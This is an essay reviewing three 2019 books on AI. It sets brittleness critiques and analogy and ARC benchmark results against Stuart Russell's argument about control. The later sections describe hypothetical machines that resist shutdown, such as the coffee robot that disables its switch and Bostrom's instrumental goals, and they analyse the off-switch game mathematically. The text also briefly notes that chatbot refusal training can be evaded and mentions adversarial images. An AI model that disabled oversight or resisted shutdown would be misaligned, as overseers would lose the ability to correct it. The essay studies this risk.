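# Three books on AI from autumn 2019: Russell on control, Marcus and Davis and Mitchell on brittleness

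## Artificial intelligence before September 2019, and the three books

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognizing a face or translating a sentence. The field dates from 1956. Four of its researchers published three books for general readers within five weeks in September and October 2019. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Rebooting AI* (2019), and Melanie Mitchell, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argued that the systems then making headlines were brittle, meaning that they did well on familiar cases and failed abruptly on slightly different ones. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), worried about nearly the opposite, that AI would succeed on its current design and people would then lose control of it.

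The two arguments are compatible, because Marcus, Davis and Mitchell were mostly describing the machines of 2019, while Russell was mostly describing machines that nobody had built yet. But each book also took a side in a public dispute that had begun five years earlier.

### Deep learning and its successes

Most of the excitement concerned deep learning, which means training networks of many layers of simple units to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense. To train a network to recognize dogs, engineers feed it a labeled photograph and measure how far its output is from the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The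 engineers' program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with a very large number of examples. Training produces a set of weights that fits the examples, and nobody writes a rule for what a dog looks like. The network's accuracy on a new photograph therefore depends a good deal on whether that photograph resembles the examples.

This kind of training, from examples with known answers, is called supervised learning. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, wrote in his answer to *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that it still supplied almost all the economic and social value of deep learning.

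Frank Rosenblatt had described a neural network in the 1950s, but by 2012 researchers had far more data and much faster chips. The data came from ImageNet, a collection that grew to more than 14 million hand-labeled pictures. From 2010 its organizers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into a thousand categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won it with AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers that they trained on graphics processors, the chips that draw images in video games. Image recognition by deep learning soon became an ordinary commercial product.

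The next famous success came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Demis Hassabis (2016), who ran DeepMind, counted this in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* as a milestone reached a decade early. AlphaGo combined deep networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself toward those that bring a reward, in this case a won game. But Hassabis also wrote on Google's blog after the match that his field was still a long way from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of intellectual tasks a human can do. Researchers call that range general intelligence, as opposed to skill at one narrow task such as playing Go.

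On February 14, 2019, the San Francisco company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that did not fit so neatly under "one narrow task", in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. OpenAI trained its 1.5 billion weights on 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. To produce text, the program predicts a word, adds it to the end and predicts again. The results could stay coherent for a page or more. Without training for these tasks, GPT-2 could also answer some questions and do a little summarizing and translating, though well below the level of specialized systems. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news, so the company held back the full model and released smaller versions in stages.

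### What the systems of 2019 could not do

OpenAI openly acknowledged GPT-2's faults. The model repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do badly on technical or obscure ones.

The underwater fires are a lapse of common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, time, causes and other people that humans use without being explicitly taught it. One standard test of common sense was the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical item, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the test-taker must decide what "it" refers to. Grammar does not settle this, but anyone who has packed a suitcase knows it is the trophy. GPT-2 got 70.7% of such questions right, beating the previous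 record of 63.7%. People score above 92%, and guessing gets half because there are two possible answers, so GPT-2 was about halfway between guessing and human performance. It came closer to human performance on a different test, filling in a missing common noun in a children's story, where it scored 93.3% against 96% for people.

A skeptic could point to the gap remaining in these numbers and say that predicting words would never close it. OpenAI guessed that performance would keep rising with more computing power and data. That was still a hypothesis in the summer of 2019, but much of the history of AI since then comes from companies acting on it.

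Controlling a body was even harder for AI than handling language. When a new *Terminator* film came out that autumn, several researchers assessed the state of the art for BBC News' *Why Terminator*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, said that the best existing systems could not even control the body of a mouse. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said that recent progress still consisted of very specific skills in controlled settings, and called talk of imminent general intelligence unrealistic. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought that "computers and statistics" would be a better name for much of what people called AI. Prominent people who built the systems thus agreed with Marcus, Davis and Mitchell that general intelligence was far away.

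### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the quarrel after it

The argument about control had reached the public in July 2014, when Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom did not claim to know whether a machine would take years or centuries to match human intelligence, but he argued that once one did, superintelligence would probably follow surprisingly quickly.

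Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine could be dangerous because it would not necessarily be wise. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial goal or a terrible one. He adds that certain intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal. A machine will usually be more likely to achieve its goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal from being changed, becomes smarter and acquires resources.

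Bostrom's example is a machine whose only objective is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture. Such a machine might convert the whole Earth into computing hardware for the calculation. It would also resist anyone who tried to turn it off, even if it had no hatred of people, because it could not finish the calculation while off. The control problem is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Bostrom thought it was very hard because most goals, once programmers turn them into code, lead to consequences that nobody wanted.

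In 2014 nobody could test the argument's premises on a machine remotely like the one Bostrom imagined. *The Guardian*'s reviewer noted that even the most sophisticated machines of the day were intelligent only in a limited sense, but thought it unwise to dismiss the danger altogether.

Famous people soon made the case much more loudly. On August 3, 2014, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Adam Pasick (2014) reproduced the messages in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In October Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence and, as Dan Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, compared it to summoning a demon. In December, in BBC News' *Stephen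 Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI could end the human race, because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate while slow biological evolution held humans back.

Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, as researchers who disagreed with them were quick to notice. Russell was, which made him harder to dismiss on those grounds. In January 2015 he drafted and was the first to sign an open letter asking his colleagues to look beyond making AI more powerful and make sure it was robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). The letter's tone was mild enough that someone who thought Musk was talking nonsense could sign it.

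Ng gave the best-known reply. In an early 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no realistic path from current software to a malevolent machine. He also thought human-level AI was distant because translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, more than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that matching it would take significantly new ideas. He thought job losses were a much more pressing concern. A year later he was still using the Mars comparison, and he told a conference covered by Fortune (2016) that he did not object to committees studying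 the problem but did not want to sit on one.

Ng allowed that dangerous AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but said that he did not know when and that nobody could do productive work on it now. The last two points are somewhat in tension. If the date is unknown, dangerous AI might come soon, and the Mars comparison works only if it is far off. Ng and Russell also disagreed about whether useful work was possible in advance.

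### Killer robots in the newspapers

Journalists already had an image for this in the *Terminator* films. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared Hawking's scenario to them in its first paragraph. In a later review, summarized in the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), researchers from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence asked why Western stories about intelligent machines have so many hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator, when Japanese fiction more often has a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

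Russell experienced the habit himself. He tells the story in his book, and Kanta Dihal (2020) retells it in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*. At a World Economic Forum meeting, someone asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. He guessed within his children's lifetime. He said this was strictly off the record and reminded the room that the meeting was under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published an article that named him and included pictures of rampaging Terminators.

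The complaint behind this story was common among researchers, but it is exaggerated as a description of the press in general. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined the pictures that six German quality newspapers and magazines printed with articles about AI. In 2019, 16% of the objects and figures shown were robots and 44% were human beings, usually the people the article was about. Another study they cite found that robots were the most common type of image in a collection of AI news from 2015 to 2019, so the answer depends on which coverage is studied.

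The text of the articles was not especially gloomy either. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 30 years of *New York Times* coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worry about losing control of AI had grown in recent years. In Britain, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of articles dealt with companies' new products, announcements and initiatives. A newspaper reader in the late 2010s probably saw more promotion of AI than warnings of catastrophe. *Rebooting AI* and Mitchell's book largely respond to that promotion, while Russell had to separate a serious argument from the pictures printed beside it.

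### The four authors and their books

Russell was a leading AI researcher and a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directed the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the field's leading textbook. More than 1,300 colleges and universities were using it by the time of his interview with Martin Ford, *Stuart J. Russell*. In 1998 he pioneered inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behavior and infers their goals. His proposal for controlling AI draws on this idea.

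Marcus is a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and in 2019 he was running another company, Robust.AI. He had also written popular books on the mind, including *Kluge* and *Guitar Zero*. Davis, a computer science professor at New York University, had spent much of his career on one of the oldest problems in AI, how to give a computer common sense. He had written a technical book on the problem, *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*.

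As a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, Mitchell worked with Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, on a computer program that makes analogies. By 2019 she was a professor at Portland State University and at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for the study of complex systems. Her book opens with Hofstadter telling her that he is terrified by the future of AI, a fear she does not share.

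Pantheon published *Rebooting AI* on September 10, 2019. In it, Marcus and Davis argue that deep learning succeeds in closed systems with fixed rules, and that AI will deserve trust in the open-ended real world only when researchers give it common sense and a real understanding of how that world works. Viking published *Human Compatible* on October 8. Russell argues that machines built to pursue fixed objectives will become dangerous as they grow more capable, and that designers should instead build machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them. Penguin issued Mitchell's book as an e-book on October 3, and Kirkus Reviews gives October 15 as the release date of the American edition from Farrar, Straus and Giroux. Mitchell argues that people overestimate what AI can do because they underestimate how complex their own intelligence is, and that machines will remain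 far from general intelligence until they can grasp meaning.

The three books seem to have come out close together by coincidence. Marcus endorsed Mitchell's book, but that is a normal courtesy between authors who agree, and there is no sign that anyone coordinated the publications. A fourth book, Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), appeared on the same day as *Human Compatible*. A writer on the library blog of Toronto Metropolitan University reviewed it together with Russell's book and *Rebooting AI*, as three responses to the question of whether deep learning was enough. What the books did share was a year of excitement about AI. The Santa Fe Institute's *New book* (2019), which announced Mitchell's, described that excitement as having reached "fever pitch", and publishers tend to want books on subjects that are attracting so much interest.

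## September and October 2019: Marcus, Davis and Mitchell on why AI was brittle

Four days before *Rebooting AI* went on sale, Marcus and Davis (2019) published a short version of its argument in *The New York Times*. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* opened with recent failures. Tesla cars on Autopilot had crashed into stopped vehicles. Amazon's face-recognition system had compared the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos and found 28 matches, all of them false. Marcus and Davis thought that these failures had a common cause and that more data would not remove it.

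### Time, space and causality

Marcus and Davis argued that deep learning finds statistical patterns but has no concepts of time, space or causality with which to interpret them. To illustrate the problem with time, they typed "Did George Washington own a computer?" into Google. A person who has never considered the question can answer it at once by comparing when Washington lived with when the computer was invented. None of Google's first ten results gave the right answer, and the top one was a news story about a computerized portrait of Martha Washington. Another Google service, which searched a huge database of books, returned 20 passages, some about Washington and some about the invention of computers, but nothing connected the two.

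They used a cheese grater to illustrate space and causality. A young child who sees one for the first time can work out why the holes have sharp edges, where the cheese falls through and which part to hold. An image classifier of 2019 could label the grater correctly, but it could not infer the grater's function from its shape. It could also learn to tell the baseball player Derek Jeter from a Siamese cat, but it did not encode the fact that there are many Siamese cats and only one Derek Jeter. It therefore had no basis for treating a photograph of two Jeters as a fake and one of two Siamese cats as ordinary.

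In the book, Marcus and Davis made the same complaint about language. People build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, which linguists call compositionality, so they can understand sentences they have never encountered before. Marcus and Davis thought deep learning lacked this ability and that no collection of examples could make up for it: "In a truly open-ended world, there will never be enough data." They expected researchers to keep patching one failure after another with new data.

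Any current chatbot can answer the Washington question correctly and explain the parts of a cheese grater. Companies achieved this mostly by training ever larger networks on ever more text, the method Marcus and Davis advised against. If the claim was that pattern-finding could never produce such answers, it was wrong.

A weaker claim is that systems trained this way answer familiar questions correctly but make mistakes on unfamiliar versions of them. Asking about Washington's computer can't test this, because the question has been in print since 2019. A test has to use problems that a system is unlikely to have seen, and Mitchell and her colleagues have spent several years building such tests.

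### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell's book describes a network that one of her graduate students trained to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. It did well on new photographs, but when the student examined which parts of the pictures affected its answers, he found that it relied partly on blurred backgrounds. Photographers focus on the animal, which blurs the background, while a landscape with no animal is usually sharp all over. The network learned to use blur because doing so reduced its error, which is all that training rewards.

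Mitchell gives a medical example of the same thing in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. In 2018 researchers reported on a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because the malignant lesions in its training images often had rulers next to them.

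An attacker can exploit the odd way a network recognizes images. The attacker leaves the weights alone and uses backpropagation to find how to change each pixel so that the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. Prospect, which reviewed the two books together, mentioned a puppy that a network classified as an ostrich after such changes, and patterns that look like random dots to people but that a network classified as an armadillo or a peacock. Researchers call these images adversarial examples.

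With chatbots, the attacker can use ordinary words. Companies train their models extensively to refuse dangerous requests, but according to Mitchell's essay, one failure that has not gone away is that people can easily get around this training by phrasing their requests carefully.

### The long tail in driving

Mitchell attributed the slow progress of self-driving cars to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common. Training data never covers them all. A car encounters red lights constantly, lane markings hidden under snow sometimes, and a snowman in the middle of the highway almost never. A human driver uses common sense to deal with the snowman. Marcus and Davis made a similar point in InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, saying that a car trained in one city might do badly in another. They guessed that self-driving cars were "perhaps a decade or so away".

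They were too pessimistic about the date, at least for city streets. By November 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Fortune reported that month on Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The same article covered an incident like those in Mitchell's book. On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls, and according to Carscoops one still had no fix.

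These two records are consistent because a crash rate is an average over mostly ordinary miles. A self-driving car doesn't get drunk, text or fall asleep, so it can crash less often than the average human driver even if it handles a row of patrol cars worse than almost any human would. Mitchell was right about where the failures would come, but Waymo did not have to solve common sense to make its cars safer, on average, than human drivers.

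### What does ijk become?

Mitchell thought machines most lacked the ability to form abstractions and make analogies. She had studied this ability since her doctoral work with Hofstadter, using letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to in the same way?"

To answer, one needs a rule for the change from abc to abd. "Replace the last letter with d" gives ijd, and "replace every c with d" leaves ijk unchanged. Most people use "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" and answer ijl. All three rules fit the single example equally well. People prefer the more abstract rule because it refers to a position and a relation rather than to particular letters, so it carries over to strings with different letters.

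If the string is iijjkk, applying the same rule literally gives iijjkl, but most people would say iijjll. They have replaced "letter" with "group of identical letters" because that keeps the point of the original change. Hofstadter and Mitchell called this conceptual slippage, and their program, Copycat, could do some of it in letter puzzles like this one. Mitchell thinks people do it all day long, whenever they recognize a new situation as another case of something they already know.

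Language models did surprisingly well on these puzzles. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, outscored the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of puzzle. But the alphabet appears all over the text that GPT-3 learned from. So in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) invented new alphabets by moving between 2 and 20 letters out of their usual order or replacing the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, and their scores barely changed from one alphabet to another. GPT-4 averaged 45%, and its scores dropped sharply as the alphabets became stranger. On the hardest puzzles, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

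Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that language models could handle altered alphabets. GPT-4 did so by writing and running a short program that converted letters to their positions in the new alphabet. Whether this counts as success depends on what the test is meant to measure. It shows that GPT-4 could work out what to calculate, but children don't solve the puzzle this way.

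Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, actually tested children. They gave five easy puzzles in each of three alphabets to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four language models. The symbol alphabet was an invented sequence of keyboard characters. The average shares of correct answers were:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
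|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o easily beat the children on the familiar alphabet but lost to them on the unfamiliar one. This is good evidence for Mitchell's view of the models of 2024, but weak evidence about those of late 2026, partly because Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That limit leaves no room to work through a problem, and today's strongest models get much of their ability from working through problems at length.

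### Puzzles with colored grids

Mitchell's group has tested such reasoning models on a different kind of puzzle. François Chollet, then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in November 2019, a few weeks after her book. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, which Mitchell and two colleagues released in 2023, has 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) summarizes the first results, in which people got 91% right and GPT-4 got 25%.

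Two years later the gap had closed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3, given the grids as numbers, solved 77% on the first attempt, compared with 73% for people. But the researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, although the numbers were only arbitrary codes for colors. When o3 could also run Python programs, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

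This is the same kind of shortcut as the blurred background, in a much more capable system. Comparing the models with people is a bit unfair, since people saw pictures and the models were given numbers, and Beger and colleagues concede that people might take similar shortcuts if they had only the numbers. When the models had to use pictures, o3's score fell to 6%, or 29% with Python. But it often described the right rule and failed to apply it, so its score on pictures understated how often it had found the right rule.

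Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether a model that has found the right rule can use it in other ways. They took 400 of Chollet's original tasks and asked five recent models to write a program for each rule, tell correct examples from incorrect ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one and work backward from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the tasks in their usual form. The share of tasks on which a model passed all five tests ranged from 21% to 58%, and on 50 newly written tasks it ranged from 1% to 8%.

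Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each of five tests would pass all of them only 44% of the time. There was also no proper human comparison, and most models ran at low reasoning effort. A more telling result is that models sometimes wrote a correct program for the rule and then gave answers that didn't match it. Of the mistakes models made on another test after writing a correct program, only 21% were consistent with that program.

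But scores on the official ARC tests, run by ARC Prize, have risen quickly. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, it had scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%.

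Anyone who thought in 2019 that deep learning could not solve these puzzles has been proved wrong. The evidence for the subtler complaint, about shortcuts and inconsistency, comes from models that are older or weaker than these. For example, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles for *ConceptARC at Scale* and tested openly downloadable models on them. The best model got 63% of individual grids right, but it solved all ten grids of a puzzle less than 24% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra might not do as badly, but it also might not do as well as a person who had understood the rule.

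### Kiwis and contaminated tests

In her 2026 essay, Mitchell extends the argument from puzzles to the benchmarks that companies advertise. Her best-known example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, since their size doesn't affect the count, but a solver who subtracts the five smaller ones gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

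The essay does not name a 2026 model that still gets the kiwi problem wrong, and the strongest ones probably don't, since AI systems now win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A right answer would not prove much, because so many people have quoted the problem that it must be in the training data. The general weakness has outlasted the models Apple used. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lists counting the characters in a word among the simple tasks that the best models still had trouble with, and *Lost in the Noise* (2026) is about reasoning models that fail when their input contains distractions.

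Such contamination is another main theme of the essay. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen many of the earlier problems. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and cofounded OpenAI, as saying in autumn 2025 that these models generalize "dramatically worse than people". His comment is useful to her argument because he isn't hostile to deep learning.

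### The remedy, and where the books differ

*Rebooting AI* proposes a plan, which Marcus and Davis explained to InfoQ. They said an AI program should start with some built-in knowledge, certainly about time, space and causality and probably about physical objects and people. It should represent concepts explicitly, as symbols, and reason about the relations between them. It should use one body of general knowledge for all its tasks instead of learning each in isolation, and add to that knowledge gradually by observing the world and interacting with it. Marcus and Davis wanted to keep deep learning as one component of such a system. They also hoped that common sense would make machines safe, which Mitchell did not promise.

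Mitchell agreed that machines needed something like the basic knowledge that infants have, but she was more doubtful that programmers could supply it, because people are unaware of much of what they know. Her book is mainly a guide to the field, and she mostly explains why the problem is hard rather than telling researchers to change direction, as Marcus and Davis do. She also saw analogy as central to intelligence, whereas they emphasized knowledge.

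Today's systems follow Marcus and Davis's plan only in part. Nobody builds concepts of time, space and causality into the leading chatbots, which are still neural networks that companies train first to predict text and then to be useful. A chatbot does draw on one body of knowledge for all its tasks, as they wanted, but that knowledge is spread over billions of weights and no one can read it as a list of facts. Explicit symbols have returned as a tool that the networks use. GPT-4 wrote a program to handle a scrambled alphabet, and o3 used Python to inspect a picture, so exact, rule-based computation did part of each job. This is closer to the hybrid Marcus and Davis had in mind than anything on the market in 2019, although the networks learned from examples how to write the programs.

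Training may also produce some of the concepts they thought engineers would have to build in. Mondorf and colleagues found that the internal representations of models solving grid puzzles formed groups according to what the puzzle required, such as moving, removing or recoloring an object, even when the puzzles looked quite different. The groups did not follow the broader ideas ConceptARC is built around, such as inside and outside.

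## October 2019: Russell on why capable AI could escape control

Russell largely agreed with Marcus, Davis and Mitchell about the AI systems of 2019. He wrote in *Human Compatible* that superhuman AI would require several breakthroughs and was quite unlikely within the next few years. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's center, listed the breakthroughs in his *Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Machines would have to understand language and common sense, build on earlier knowledge as human cultures do, organize small actions into larger ones, and decide what to think about next.

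But Russell did not find the distance reassuring. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows only that a breakthrough can come without warning.

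Russell answered Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book. He argued that when to start work on a danger depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act.

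### The standard model and King Midas

Russell thinks the problem begins with how researchers define intelligence. They call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply one and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. Engineers also use it when they design an autopilot to minimize a cost function, as do statisticians when they minimize an error.

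The scheme works well for Go, because the rules define exactly what winning is. Outside games, people can't write down everything they care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food and his daughter. He cared about both but had not thought to exclude them. A machine with an incomplete objective may likewise sacrifice a great deal of something its designers left out for a tiny gain in something they included.

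A weak machine with a bad objective is usually just a nuisance, because its owner notices the problem and corrects it. A more capable machine finds more extreme ways to achieve the objective and is harder to stop. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence would not lead it to a better objective. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that it might well understand them, but nothing in its objective would make them matter to it.

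Russell thought a small version of this was already visible on social media. The software that selects posts is typically designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. It can do this by showing people things they like. Russell argued that it does better by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He blamed this software for the resurgence of fascism, among other things.

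This example is disputed, and it is weaker than the rest of his argument. A program that only picks the post most likely to get the next click is not rewarded for changing someone's politics over the following year. Russell's mechanism works as he describes it only if designers reward the program for clicks over a long period and the program learns that its choices change people's views. People may also become more extreme for reasons unrelated to the software, so the incentive could be real without explaining much of recent political history.

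### Why not switch it off?

Many AI researchers told Russell that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. He answers with the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, it will fail, or as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A plan that leaves the switch working therefore has a slightly lower chance of success than an otherwise identical plan that disables it, so a robot that is good at comparing plans will disable the switch.

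Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. Russell's argument doesn't depend on such an instinct, because staying on is useful for almost any objective, as it was for Bostrom's machine working on the Riemann hypothesis.

The argument requires a machine that can predict what the switch does, can interfere with it, and chooses its actions by how well they serve a fixed objective. No commercial robot of 2019 came close to meeting all three conditions. It is less clear whether later systems meet the last one, because engineers train them instead of writing their goals directly.

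### The three principles

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes that a machine's only objective be to satisfy human preferences, that it start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them be human behavior. These principles are for designers, who would have to turn them into working mathematics.

Part of that mathematics is the assistance game, a formal model with two players, a person and a machine. Both get the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and updates the probabilities as it watches what the person does. It can ask questions, and the person can teach it. If the person likes coffee, the machine gets its reward when the person drinks coffee and gains nothing from having coffee itself.

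Interpreting behavior is hard, though. Someone who asks for a coffee probably assumes there is a reasonably priced one nearby. If the nearest one costs hundreds of dollars, the machine should go back and ask. People also act from habit, make mistakes and change their minds. Russell acknowledges that connecting behavior to preferences will take help from psychology and neuroscience.

The problem gets worse when more than one person is involved, and Russell did not claim to have solved that case. If Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, a machine devoted to Harriet might arrange for Ivan to be even later. If the machine instead gives everyone's welfare equal weight, it may leave Harriet and go to help people in Somalia, who need it more, and then nobody will buy such a machine.

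### The off-switch game

The claim that uncertainty makes machines defer has a simple mathematical basis. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, analyzes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person is rational, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

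Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e.

| The robot's choice | Rational person | Person who errs with probability e |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 6 | 6 − 14e |

Waiting is better than switching off only if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10, as in the standard model, gains nothing by waiting for a rational person and loses something by waiting for one who might be wrong. It therefore has no reason to let a person switch it off.

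Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. With a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a person who makes mistakes, they assumed that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

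σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where E[π′] is how strongly, on average, the person's decision responds to the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty thus helps only to the extent that her decisions follow her interests. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later dropped the bell curve and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

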